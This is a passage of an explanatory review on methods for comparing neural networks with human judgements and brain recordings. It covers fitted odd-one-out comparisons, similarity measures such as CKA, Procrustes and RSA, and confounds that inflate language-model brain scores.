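The same group later changed the networks themselves. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) fitted one large network to the THINGS choices, where it reached 61.7% accuracy. They used this teacher network to label many new triplets of ImageNet photographs, then retrained the weights of several other networks on those labels.

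They tested the result on new judgements from 473 people. On triplets that required comparing broad categories, the networks' accuracy rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. This is higher than the 61.9% agreement among people, which is possible because the networks' target was the majority answer, which is easier to predict than one person's answer. The networks' uncertainty also came to correlate with how long people took to answer.

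Retraining also improved the networks' ability to classify images from a single example per category in 32 of 40 tests, and raised their accuracy by up to 9.5 points on photographs chosen because networks tend to get them wrong. These gains are better evidence of a useful change than a higher odd-one-out score alone. But retraining made the networks much more alike, so they are less useful as competing hypotheses about human vision. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that their method ignores context and differences between people, and that perfectly matching human judgement, including its flaws, may not be desirable.

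### Simulated experiments with a known answer

Avitan and Golan used model recovery to test whether a fitted comparison would identify the right network if people's choices really came from one of the candidates plus a linear transformation. In model recovery, researchers generate data from a known model and check whether their method selects that model.

Avitan and Golan first fitted each of the 20 networks to 4.5 million human choices. They then calibrated each network's temperature, which controls how consistent its answers are, because unrealistically consistent answers would make the problem too easy. About 30 people had judged each of 1,000 triplets, and a person's answer matched the majority of the others 67.8% of the time. Avitan and Golan set each temperature so that the network's most likely answer had an average probability of 67.8% on those triplets.

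In each simulation, one fitted network generated answers to new random triplets, in place of the human participants. Avitan and Golan then went back to the original activity of all 20 networks, including the one that had generated the answers, and fitted a new W for each to the synthetic answers. They scored each network on triplets of held-out images, and a simulation succeeded if the generating network scored highest. They ran 600 simulations, 30 per network, at each of 18 dataset sizes.

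With a few thousand training triplets, the comparison picked the right network less than 20% of the time, where guessing would give 5%. With 100,000, which Avitan and Golan describe as typical of a small-scale experiment, it picked the right one less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, it did so less than 80% of the time, and accuracy had levelled off.

A possible explanation is that networks with more units have more weights to fit. Avitan and Golan therefore reduced every network to its 500 main directions of variation, so that every W was the same size, but recovery didn't improve. With ten more networks in the comparison, recovery levelled off near 70%.

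Many of these errors confused quite different networks, which is more likely to mislead than confusing two near-identical ones. In the set of 30, the winner had the same type of training objective as the generating network in only 73.7% of simulations, and the same type of architecture (convolutional or transformer) in 70.3%, where guessing would give about half.

The errors also favoured particular networks, most often CLIP ResNet-50, which has the highest fitted score on the real human data. It leads ViT-L/16 by 0.3 points on that data, and no network was significantly better than all the others. Since CLIP ResNet-50 often wins when another network produced the answers, its first place is weak evidence that people represent objects as it does.

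### Why the wrong network wins

Avitan and Golan used a regression to look for the causes. For every pair of networks, they subtracted the other network's accuracy from the generating network's accuracy on the same synthetic answers, then tested which properties of the two networks predicted the difference.

One cause was how far fitting to the human data had shifted a network's geometry, meaning the pattern of distances among all 1,854 images. The shift is 1 minus the correlation between the distances before and after fitting, and it ranged from 0.17 for CLIP ResNet-50 to 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2. Networks that had shifted a lot were harder to recover when they generated the answers, and less likely to beat another network when that other network had generated them.

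This probably happens because fitting moves every network towards the same human-like arrangement, so the synthetic answers are similar whichever network produced them. A network that started far from this arrangement has to relearn a large transformation from noisy choices, while a penalty pulls W towards leaving the network unchanged. A network that started nearby has much less to learn, so it can predict the answers better than the network that produced them.

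The other cause was effective dimensionality, which measures over how many directions a network's activity varies:

ED = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along direction i. ED is 10 if the variance is equal in ten directions and zero elsewhere, and close to 1 if nearly all of it is in one direction. After fitting to the human choices, ED was 16 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 218 for EfficientNet-B7. Networks with a high ED after fitting were harder to recover, presumably because the same number of choices has to determine more directions. The evidence for this cause is weaker than for shifted geometry. When Avitan and Golan replaced ED with another measure of dimensionality, its effect was no longer significant, while the effect of shifted geometry remained. With only 20 networks, the regression can't separate such properties very precisely.

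All these failures occurred on held-out images. Held-out data guard against fitting noise, but the wrong network in these simulations has learned a real pattern that also holds for new images. Its score shows that a linear transformation of its activity can reproduce the pattern, but the same is true of several other networks.

### How much fitting to allow

The obvious remedy is to allow less fitting. When Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with smaller matrices and with none, recovery improved as flexibility fell, but accuracy on the human data fell once the fitting became too restricted. Averaged over the 20 networks, accuracy was 55.5% with the full matrix, 55.7% with a matrix of 30 columns, 49.4% with one weight per unit and 43.2% for the direct comparison. For a layer of 1,024 units, a researcher could therefore use 30 columns, which means about 31,000 weights instead of a million,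 without losing any accuracy.

The good recovery under direct comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the simulations always generated and scored the answers with the same flexibility. Without fitting, the generating network has exactly the right probabilities, so only sampling noise can stop it from scoring best. The simulations don't show how often a direct comparison would pick the wrong network if people's choices came from a reweighted version of a network, as with the lizard and the dog.

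Some reweighting is probably needed. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites a 1986 finding by the psychologist Robert Nosofsky that distances in a geometric space match human judgements very well once the weight of each dimension can vary with the context. A network trained to label photographs is not trained to match the weights that people use in an odd-one-out task. The fitted matrices also generalise beyond one experiment: in the 2022 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, matrices learned from THINGS improved the match to two other datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

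People also differ from one another, so a test is too strict for a network if no person could pass it as a model of another person. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose allowing exactly the transformations needed to map one individual's brain activity onto another's. In their simulations, an intermediate mapping told a network's layers apart better than very strict or very flexible ones did. They conclude that there is "no inherent tradeoff" between prediction and identification. This doesn't contradict Avitan and Golan, because telling rival models apart is a different task from telling layers or brain areas apart, but it suggests that the right kind of flexibility matters more than the amount.

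Nobody can yet say which kind of fitted comparison is right for odd-one-out choices. The usual analysis pools everyone's answers and fits a single matrix W to them, which ignores differences between people. THINGS has an average of about 380 answers per participant, far too few to estimate a large matrix for each person. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) fits each person separately, but with only one weight for each of 1,792 features and without mixing features.

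Real comparisons are probably harder than the simulated ones, because the true model of human judgement isn't among the candidates. Avitan and Golan therefore treat good recovery as a minimum requirement. They also suggest selecting triplets on which the fitted networks disagree, since the networks mostly give the same answer to random ones. The selected triplets could distinguish the networks with far fewer trials, even with a flexible W.

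## Comparing network activity with recordings from visual cortex

Fitted comparisons can pick the wrong network because they let researchers reweight its activity freely. With brain recordings, researchers can avoid this by choosing a stricter measure from the many available. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, collected about 100 similarity measures from 14 software packages. But with strict measures, whatever varies most in the recordings dominates the score, whether or not it matters for the task.

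### CKA, Bures similarity and the Procrustes angle

The recordings form a table X, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each neuron or voxel. The network's activity forms a table Y, with the same rows and a column for each unit. Subtracting each column's mean leaves only the differences between stimuli.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two further tables. Let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of the brain's responses to stimuli i and j, which is large if both stimuli push the same neurons in the same direction. Let Lᵢⱼ be the same quantity for the network. CKA is the overlap between K and L, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

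CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / (√Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

Normalised Bures similarity (NBS) compares the responses directly. Picture each system's responses as a cloud of points, one per stimulus. Rotate or flip the network's cloud until it lines up with the brain's as well as possible, then take the cosine between the two:

NBS(X, Y) = max over rotations Q of Σᵢ xᵢ · (Q yᵢ) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in X. If one system has fewer columns, columns of zeros make up the difference.

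Angular Procrustes distance is the angle with that cosine:

θ = arccos NBS(X, Y)

The angle is 0° for clouds of the same shape and 90° for clouds with nothing in common. For any one set of recordings, NBS and the angle rank networks in the same order and differ only in the spacing between networks.

The table shows which changes to a network's activity leave each score the same. A rotation turns the whole cloud of points without changing the distances between them. A general linear map can also stretch the cloud in one direction, which strengthens a faint signal.

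| Measure | Rotation | Rescaling by one factor | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | same score | same score | score can change |
| NBS and Procrustes angle | same score | same score | score can change |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | same score | same score | score can change |
| RSA with correlation distances | score can change | same score | score can change |
| Linear predictivity without a penalty | same score | same score | same score |

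With a ridge penalty, linear predictivity loses some of this invariance, because a faint signal needs large weights and the penalty discourages them.

Two measures with the same invariances can still disagree. CKA is mathematically a form of RSA that centres the two tables of squared Euclidean distances and takes the cosine between them. When Cloos and colleagues left out the centring, a high score on one measure no longer implied a high score on the other.

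### A high score without the task information

Suppose a monkey sees four photographs: a dog facing left, a dog facing right, a car facing left and a car facing right. Its brain activity has two independent components. One is +3 for dogs and −3 for cars, so its variance is 9. The other is +1 for objects facing left and −1 for objects facing right, so its variance is 1. A model reproduces only the category component.

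When the components are independent, the CKA formula reduces to sums over their variances. The numerator is 9 × 9 = 81 and the denominator is √(9² + 1²) × 9 = 81.5, so CKA is 0.994. For NBS, the best overlap is 9 and the denominator is √(9 + 1) × √9 = 9.49, so NBS is 0.949, which corresponds to an angle of 18°.

If the monkey's task is to report which way the object faces, this model lacks the necessary information, because its activity is the same for both dogs and the same for both cars. A second model that reproduces only the direction component could do the task perfectly, but it scores far worse on every measure.

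| Measure | Category only | Direction only |
|---|---|---|
| CKA ↑ | 0.994 | 0.110 |
| NBS ↑ | 0.949 | 0.316 |
| Procrustes angle ↓ | 18° | 72° |
| Variance explained by a fitted linear map ↑ | 90% | 10% |

A fitted map doesn't solve the problem. It can strengthen a faint signal in the model, but here the model lacks the signal, and the score still weights each component by its variance in the brain. Averaging correlations over voxels also makes the result depend on how the components are distributed across them. The category model's average correlation is 0.5 if each of two voxels carries a different component, but 0.95 if both voxels carry equal mixtures of the two.

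CKA is the least sensitive measure to losing a small component because it squares the variances. Cloos and colleagues derived that when noise of equal variance replaces one component, CKA equals the remaining components' share of the summed squared variances, and NBS equals their share of the summed variances. In the example, replacing the direction component with noise gives a CKA of 81/82 = 0.988 and an NBS of 9/10 = 0.90. The angle is 26°, more than a quarter of the scale from 0° to 90°, although the component has only a tenth of the variance. The formulas closely matched the results when Cloos and colleagues replaced single components in recordings from five experiments on monkeys.

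### Optimising data for a high score

To find out what a high similarity score requires, Cloos and colleagues used synthetic data instead of a network's activity. They started with a table of random noise, the same size as a set of monkey recordings, and adjusted its entries step by step to raise one measure of its similarity to the recordings. During this process, they trained a decoder on the synthetic data to read out a task variable, such as whether the monkey had to attend to the colour or the motion of dots. The recordings came from visual areas, prefrontal cortex, the frontal eye field and motor cortex.

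High scores did not guarantee that the decoder would work. On the frontal eye field recordings, scores for CKA and unpenalised linear regression came close to 1 even though the synthetic data held less information about the task than the recordings did. Penalised regression with cross-validation had the same problem at some penalty strengths.

Cloos and colleagues also noted the score at which the decoder had recovered most of the task information available in the recordings. For one set of prefrontal recordings, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. It also varied between datasets, so there is no general threshold for a good score. An angular Procrustes score above 0.5, where 1 means an angle of 0°, might count as good for the prefrontal recordings, but the frontal eye field recordings required more than 0.8.

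The synthetic data captured the components of the recordings roughly in order of variance. With angular Procrustes, it captured the smaller ones at much lower scores than with CKA, as the formulas predict. When the researchers replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same variances, the synthetic data captured the components at nearly the same scores. The score at which a component is captured therefore depends largely on how variance is distributed in the recordings, and hardly at all on what the neurons encode.

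In another test, the researchers tried to reach chosen values of two similarity scores at once. For the frontal eye field, a high angular Procrustes score always came with a high CKA score, but a high CKA score could occur with a wide range of Procrustes scores. This is a reason to prefer Procrustes if only one can be reported.

Synthetic data built to score well on a metric are an extreme case, and these results don't show how often a trained network gets a high score without the relevant information. But the measures also disagreed about recurrent networks trained on the same tasks as the monkeys. Cloos and colleagues compared these networks with a baseline made by averaging each recorded neuron's activity over all conditions, which kept the neuron's typical time course but removed everything that depended on the stimulus. On some measures most of the trained networks scored above this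 baseline, and on others most scored below it.

### High CKA from random numbers

CKA can also be high when two systems have nothing in common. In Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, the cause is having few stimuli and many features, which is the usual situation in brain imaging. For N stimuli and two tables of unrelated random numbers with P₁ and P₂ columns, the expected score is about

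CKA ≈ 1 / √[(1 + (N + 1)/P₁) (1 + (N + 1)/P₂)]

which approaches 1 as both tables get wider. The reason is that in a space with many dimensions, random responses to different stimuli are nearly at right angles. Their dot products are small next to each response's product with itself, so K and L both have large values on the diagonal and little elsewhere, and the diagonals match.

Murphy and colleagues used fMRI data for 720 images from the THINGS collection. Their three participants had on average 997 voxels in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 112 in the left fusiform face area. If a network layer had 100,000 units, and both the layer and the voxels contained only noise, the formula would give a score of 0.76 for V1 and 0.37 for the face area. A researcher could mistake this difference for evidence that the layer resembles early visual cortex more than the face area.

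A simple check is to shuffle the brain's responses so that they are paired with the wrong images, since any remaining similarity is unrelated to what the person saw. For two convolutional networks, ordinary CKA scores for fMRI were only slightly higher with the correct pairing than with a shuffled one. Scores for magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields of brain activity, did not differ between the two pairings.

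A debiased version of CKA removes the diagonal and adjusts the centring to match. Its score was near zero for random and shuffled data, and positive for the fMRI data in the correct order. It also showed that early visual areas resemble a network's early layers and later areas resemble later layers, a known pattern that ordinary CKA had hidden. But large components still dominate the debiased score. With many photographs of dogs and cars, the category-only model would still score about 0.99.

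### High RSA from one pixel

RSA compares distances between stimuli, so it does not show which features of the stimuli produced those distances. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one system that responds to how shiny objects are and another that responds to their shape. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from them in both, so the two systems can produce similar distance tables.

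To test how far this can go, they trained copies of a standard convolutional network, VGG-16, on small photographs in ten categories. They trained one copy on the ordinary photographs and the others on photographs with one added pixel, whose position indicated the category. These other networks classified perfectly with the pixel and at about chance without it, so they had learned to classify by the pixel rather than the object.

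The researchers had placed one network's pixels so that the distances between them followed the distances between categories in the ordinary network. On images with the pixels, that network's RSA score with the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. Other placements gave much lower scores. The same method worked with recordings from macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of object recognition. A network that relied on a small patch had as high an RSA score with these recordings as a network trained on natural images.

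The researchers copied the brain's distances into the pixel positions, which no ordinary image set would do. Their last experiment partly answers this objection. They placed the pixels by category alone, with animate things in one part of the image, inanimate things in another, and faces and bodies grouped within the animate part. The resulting network matched human IT cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. Any feature that varies with the category hierarchy, such as colour or texture, might produce the same result.

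The networks were given images with the added pixels, but the monkeys and people saw the images without them. In an ordinary comparison both systems get the same images, so a natural confound would have to be in those images already. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that confounds produced any published result. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* goes further, arguing that such confounds probably exist in the image sets researchers use, and recommends experiments that alter images to remove them.

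### Which measures track behaviour

If two networks behave differently, a useful measure of their internal activity should show a difference. Bo and colleagues tested this with their 19 networks on 20 image datasets. They trained a linear classifier on each network's late-layer activity and compared the classifiers' answers in several ways, including error consistency. They then checked whether pairs of networks with similar activity, according to each measure, also gave similar answers.

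| Measure of internal similarity | Correlation with similarity in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| Canonical correlation analysis | 0.22 |

Bo and colleagues attribute linear predictivity's weak result to its flexibility. A linear fit can predict an untrained network's activity well from a trained network's, even though the two behave quite differently. Canonical correlation analysis is even more flexible, because it looks for weighted sums of both systems' units that correlate as strongly as possible, so the same explanation may apply to it.

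Four of the networks had random weights, and the measures that did best on behaviour were also best at separating these from the trained networks. Some of the high correlations may therefore reflect that easy distinction. The ranking might differ among trained networks alone, which is the comparison researchers usually care about.

CKA's good result here seems to conflict with its failures on monkey recordings. One possible explanation is that the networks had learned to classify images, so much of the variance in their late layers probably comes from differences between categories. In a brain, only a small part of the activity may matter for the current task. A measure dominated by large components would then track behaviour in these networks but could fail to track it in the brain. Because Bo and colleagues compared networks only with one another, their ranking shouldn't be applied to brain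 data without further testing.

### Comparing only the part that serves the task

Qian and colleagues compared networks with monkeys using decision variable correlation, which avoids the problem of small components because it compares only the images' positions along the direction that best separates two categories. In the example with dogs and cars, a researcher interested in left and right would look for the direction that separates left from right. The category-only model has no such direction, so its high variance elsewhere would not raise its score.

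The recordings came from two macaques that saw 3,200 images of objects such as boats, chairs and faces on natural backgrounds. Each monkey contributed about 100 neurons from IT cortex and V4, an intermediate visual area. So few neurons give a noisy estimate of the positions, which lowers any correlation. To correct for this, Qian and colleagues split each system's neurons or units into two halves and computed

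corrected correlation = r_cross / r_self

where r_cross is the average correlation between one system's halves and the other's, and r_self is the average correlation between halves of the same system (both are geometric means). If r_cross is 0.30 and r_self is 0.75, the corrected value is 0.40.

The 43 ImageNet networks had an average similarity of 0.29 to the monkeys, compared with 0.57 between monkeys. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were less similar to the monkeys (correlation of −0.70), and recordings from another monkey in a separate experiment showed the same trend. Earlier studies that used fitted maps to predict neural responses had found the opposite trend, at least up to moderate accuracy.

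Two popular ways of improving networks either left their similarity to the monkeys unchanged or reduced it. Adversarial training adds images altered slightly to fool the network, so that it learns to resist them. Nine networks trained this way had an average correlation of 0.27 with the monkeys. Their correlation with one another was 0.69, so the training had made them alike but no more like the monkeys. Another 13 networks, trained on larger or richer datasets, averaged 0.24 with the monkeys.

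As a baseline, the raw pixel values, with no network, correlated at 0.15 with recordings from one monkey and 0.20 with those from the other. Measured from this baseline instead of zero, the ImageNet networks close only about 30% of the gap to the agreement between monkeys. Qian and colleagues suspect that simple outlines in the computer-generated images account for some of the similarity. If the less accurate networks preserve more of the pixel pattern, that could also contribute to the negative trend, but nobody has tested this.

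The method depends on the researcher choosing the right task. The monkeys only looked at the images, and an algorithm found the directions in their neural activity that were used to make the decisions. It is not known whether a monkey's brain would use the same directions to tell cars from planes. The figure of 0.57 also comes from a single comparison between two monkeys, so it is weak evidence of how much individuals vary.

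### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Feather and colleagues proposed the NeuroAI Turing Test, which uses the similarity between different individuals' brains as the standard for a network. Researchers choose a measure, score the brains against each other, and then score the network against those brains. The network passes if its activity is as similar to a brain as another individual's is.

Höfling and colleagues applied the test to 47 vision networks and fMRI data from ten people who watched over 1,000 three-second video clips. The networks included image classifiers, networks that match images with captions, and V-JEPA 2, a family of video networks trained to predict hidden parts of a clip. The researchers computed linear predictivity and RSA for each of 19 visual regions.

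On linear predictivity, the best networks matched or exceeded the brain-to-brain scores in almost every region. On RSA they did not, so whether a network passes this test depends on the measure. Passing on linear predictivity also didn't require explaining most of the variance in people's responses. In V4, the best networks explained 24% of it. Measurement noise makes one person's scan a poor predictor of another's, but a network's activity has none. A network can therefore predict a brain better than another brain does without being more similar to it.

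Höfling and colleagues also computed a higher reference score by averaging nine people's data to predict the tenth person's. Averaging reduces the noise, and they suggest this score may be a more meaningful target.

In most regions, several networks with different designs and training were effectively tied for best. The researchers bootstrapped across the ten people to get a 95% interval for the best network's average score, and counted any network whose average fell in that interval as equivalent to the best. This rule is somewhat generous, since a direct test of the differences might show that some of these networks score worse than the best.

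### Patterns across regions

To separate the tied networks, Höfling and colleagues compared each one with all the other regions. One person's V1 is more similar to another person's V1 than to that person's face area, and its similarity to each region in between forms a characteristic profile. A network layer that truly resembles V1 should have the same profile. A layer that matches V1 and much later areas equally well may contain a mixture of features from which researchers can predict almost anything.

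The researchers computed each region's profile from pairs of people and correlated it with the networks' profiles. The human profiles were very consistent across people. For six of the 19 regions, they also resembled the pattern of physical connections between brain areas more than chance would predict. Those connections were measured in 1,065 other people.

No network matched the human profiles as well as people matched one another. Networks with nearly equal scores in a region often had quite different profiles, and the V-JEPA 2 networks, which had the highest overall scores, matched the human profiles poorly in most regions. When the researchers required a network to be equivalent to the best one on both score and profile, they were left with far fewer candidates for most regions.

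This evidence is the basis for their distinction between a predictive tool and a computational model, which must work the way the brain does as well as predict its activity. Linear predictivity directly tests how well a network serves as a predictive tool, which researchers can use to choose stimuli for an experiment or, as Bo and colleagues suggest, in a brain–computer interface. A high score in one region is weak evidence that a network is a computational model.

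### Testing a near-human score

In the 2026 study, one version of V-JEPA 2 has the highest RSA score relative to the score between two people. It reaches 86% of that score in V6, a region towards the back of the brain. Taken alone, this figure suggests that V-JEPA 2 represents videos almost as human V6 does.

The underlying correlations are much less impressive, at 0.20 between the network's distance table and V6 and only about 0.23 between the tables of two people. Both are low enough that very different systems could reach them. Höfling and colleagues make the general point that a system can be poorly aligned with a brain in many more ways than it can be strongly aligned. The averaged-brain reference would be a harder target than the correlation between two people.

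The RSA score also varies widely across closely related networks. Three other versions of V-JEPA 2 reach 66%, 65% and 35% of the human score in V6. The versions at 66% and 35% have almost the same linear predictivity, explaining 15% and 14% of the variance. Either the RSA scores reflect a real difference in geometry that fitting a map obscures, or they reflect something largely unrelated to how well the network predicts V6.

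A confound such as motion could be responsible. If some clips contain a lot of motion and others almost none, any system sensitive to motion will place the two groups far apart, whatever else it computes. The network with the next-highest RSA score in V6, at 70%, also learned from videos. This is only a guess about these clips, but RSA can't rule it out, and the profile test can't fully rule it out because the main analysis also uses RSA and the same clips.

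V-JEPA 2 also led overall on linear predictivity, so its usefulness for predicting responses to video doesn't depend on RSA. Testing the claim that it represents videos as V6 does requires a different experiment. Researchers could show people and the network new clips with the amount of motion held constant, or change the motion while keeping the objects the same, and see whether the similarity remains.

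## Language models and brain recordings: how much a simple baseline explains

Motion was only a guess at what explains V-JEPA 2's score in V6. In language research, scientists have built models of the suspected confounds and scored them against the same brain recordings used to score language models. They were testing the claim that a language model's internal activity predicts people's brain responses to text so well that the two may share computations.

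The most cited version of the claim comes from Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), who scored 43 models on three sets of recordings in *The neural architecture of language*. The best was GPT2-XL, a 2019 model trained to predict the next word of a text. Models that predicted words better also tended to have higher brain scores (r = 0.44), which Schrimpf and colleagues took as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) put a similar idea in the title of *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*.

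Untrained models also did surprisingly well. GPT2-XL with random weights averaged about 51% of the noise ceiling, so Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that architecture alone might make a model's activity more brain-like.

### Computing a brain score for text

The score is linear predictivity, computed here from one layer's activity for each sentence, word or two-second stretch of the text that people read or heard. Schrimpf and colleagues divided the correlation by the noise ceiling and reported the score for each model's best layer.

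| Dataset | Recording | People | Text | Ceiling | GPT2-XL, share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | fMRI | 10 | 627 sentences in 168 short passages | 0.32 | close to 100% |
| Fedorenko2016 | electrodes on the brain's surface | 5 | 52 sentences, shown word by word | 0.17 | close to 100% |
| Blank2014 | fMRI | 5 | 8 spoken stories | 0.20 | 32% |

The ceilings are low, so a score of 100% on Pereira2018 corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.32, which explains roughly a tenth of the variance in the responses.

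### Predicting the brain from time alone

Schrimpf and colleagues tested their models on held-out data, but they used shuffled splits, which assign individual sentences to the training or test set at random. One sentence from a passage can therefore be in the training set while another is in the test set. Contiguous splits hold out whole passages instead.

Suppose a passage has four sentences about beekeeping, and a voxel responds to them with 2.0, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.2. The voxel's average response over the whole experiment is 0. The four responses are close together partly because the blood-oxygen signal changes slowly, and partly because the sentences share a topic. A shuffled split puts the third sentence in the test set and the other three in the training set.

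Suppose a feature is 1 for every sentence in this passage and 0 for every other sentence. Least squares gives it a weight of 2.2, the mean of the three training responses. The prediction for the third sentence is therefore 2.2, an error of 0.4. Predicting the overall average would give an error of 2.6. With one such feature for each passage, the predictions can correlate well with the recordings, even though the features contain no information about the words.

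A contiguous split puts all four sentences in the test set. The feature is then 0 throughout training, so the regression can't learn a weight for it and predicts the overall average.

The same shortcut can help a language model. The model processes each sentence with the earlier ones as context, so its activity is similar for neighbouring sentences, and a regression can use that similarity to identify which passage a sentence came from.

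To measure the effect, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that encodes only how close sentences are in time (*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, 2024). They gave each sentence its own feature, then blurred the features so that those of neighbouring sentences in a passage overlap. Different passages share no features, so the model can't predict anything under contiguous splits.

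Under shuffled splits, this time model beat GPT2-XL in both Pereira2018 experiments. On Fedorenko2016 it did 92% as well as GPT2-XL. On Blank2014 it explained over 100 times as much variance, mainly because GPT2-XL explained almost none. With contiguous splits, GPT2-XL did not predict any of Blank2014's 60 brain regions significantly better than a constant did.

The choice of split also changed which layers looked most like the brain. On Pereira2018, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored best with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored best with contiguous ones. Layer scores under the two kinds of split were negatively correlated (−0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments), so a researcher using shuffled splits would have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion about which layers most resemble the brain from one using contiguous splits.

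### What sentence length and position explain

Contiguous splits remove the advantage of knowing which passage a sentence came from, but other simple signals recur in every passage. Feghhi and colleagues tested two of them, the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage, on Pereira2018. Together they accounted for 98% and 100% of the variance that untrained GPT2-XL explained in the two experiments. Adding the untrained network to these two signals did not significantly improve predictions for any voxel after correction for multiple tests.

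An untrained network can encode sentence length because each layer contains a function that suppresses most negative values, which raises the average of random inputs from zero to above zero. Feghhi and colleagues represented a sentence by summing the activity over its words, so the total grows with each word. The network can also encode a sentence's position because GPT2-XL adds a vector to each word according to its place in the text. In an untrained model these vectors are random, but they are the same for every passage, so the representations of the third sentences of two passages are partly alike.

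For the trained model, the researchers added features in order of increasing complexity. They started with static word embeddings, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. They then added embeddings that distinguish a word's senses, such as a computer mouse from the animal. Finally, they added representations of sentence structure, which they made by averaging a language model's activity over 100 sentences with the same structure but different words.

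To measure the overlap with GPT2-XL, they computed

Ω = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_GPT2-XL

where R² is the share of variance explained in held-out data. If GPT2-XL explains 4%, the simple features 3% and both together 4.5%, GPT2-XL adds 1.5 points, and the simple features account for 62.5% of what it explained.

| Features | R², first experiment | R², second experiment | Ω, first | Ω, second |
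|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and position | 1.34% | 3.14% | 39% | 61% |
| + static word embeddings | 2.48% | 3.95% | 81% | 90% |
| + word senses | 2.60% | 3.98% | 86% | 93% |
| + sentence structure | 2.68% | 4.25% | 90% | 98% |
| + GPT2-XL | 3.19% | 4.49% | | |
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.15% | 3.71% | | |

(For Ω, the researchers chose the best combination of features separately for each voxel, so it doesn't follow exactly from the R² columns.)

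In the second experiment, length, position and static embeddings predicted the brain recordings better than GPT2-XL did. When the researchers chose the best combination of features for each voxel, adding GPT2-XL to these three raised the variance explained from 2.85% to 3.62% in the first experiment and from 4.78% to 5.28% in the second. In this analysis, the model's handling of words in context can explain at most that increase, and word senses and sentence structure account for part of it.

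### The same recordings with 45 models

In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to 45 models, including recurrent networks and the more recent Llama 3.2. They replaced sentence length with word rate, the number of words in a sentence or in two seconds of a story. Position and word rate accounted for over 98% of what untrained GPT2-XL explained on all three datasets. For trained GPT2-XL, the simple features accounted for over 80% of what the model explained on Fedorenko2016 and nearly all of the little it explained on Blank2014. On Pereira2018, where the features included static embeddings, they accounted for over 85%. Three other trained models gave similar results.

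They also found that the comparison between models depends on how researchers extract the models' activations. A language model has a separate set of activations for every token (a word or part of a word), but fMRI gives one response per sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues used the activations at the last token, which in Pereira2018 is always a full stop. Researchers can also average or sum the activations over the sentence.

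Using the last token to represent a sentence favours models that read only from left to right, like GPT2-XL, over models that use context on both sides. On Pereira2018, even with contiguous splits, left-to-right models were significantly better in 51% of pairwise comparisons when the last token was used, but in fewer than 10% when tokens were averaged or summed. A likely reason is that only the last token in a left-to-right model has the whole sentence as context, while every token does in a model that uses both sides. Summing introduces a different bias, because it makes the result depend on sentence length.

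The link between next-word prediction and brain scores also depended on the analysis. With contiguous splits, the link was significant only when Hadidi and colleagues included static embedding models, which do poorly on both measures. Among models that use context, it was not significant on any of the three datasets.

Schrimpf and colleagues argued that their scores could not be a quirk of one dataset, because models that did well on one tended to do well on the others. Hadidi and colleagues found the same agreement with shuffled splits. With contiguous splits and without the static models, only one of nine correlations between datasets was significant. All three datasets contain neighbouring moments that resemble each other, so shuffled splits can favour the same models on all three. Agreement between datasets under shuffled splits is therefore weak evidence that the scores are valid.

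### Position as confound and as content

Ω assigns all the variance that the simple features share with the language model to the simple features, so a high value does not prove that the model's success is spurious. In Fedorenko2016, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as people build up the meaning of a sentence. Word position predicts this rise, but a correct model of how people build up meaning would also predict it. Hadidi and colleagues therefore leave open whether the position signals in Fedorenko2016 and Pereira2018 reflect position itself, linguistic content that varies with position, or both.

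The position signal in Blank2014 looks more like an artefact. It appears at the beginnings of stories, and Antonello and colleagues had earlier found a similar signal in the first 100 seconds of other recordings and left those seconds out of the test data.

The position baseline resembles the centre blob in saliency research, which also scores well without using any content. But people do look at the middle of photographs, so a model of gaze should predict this centre bias. A signal that ramps up at the start of every story, however, may be an artefact of the recording, and predicting it should not count in a language model's favour.

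### Studies that avoid shuffled splits

The criticism applies to fewer studies than its first version implied. The 2025 preprint *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* attributed the connections between models and brains in the three datasets largely to "fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". Nastase (2025), in a public review in *Open reviews*, agreed with its criticism of shuffled splits but warned that readers would overgeneralise. Several of the main research groups already used contiguous splits or tested on separate stories, and many fMRI studies since 2016 had controlled for word rate.

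The published version draws narrower conclusions than the preprint, limiting them to the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues used. It lists 28 studies on other datasets, only one of which used shuffled splits. It also avoids a smaller data leak that Nastase noticed in the preprint, which standardised the predictors before splitting the data.

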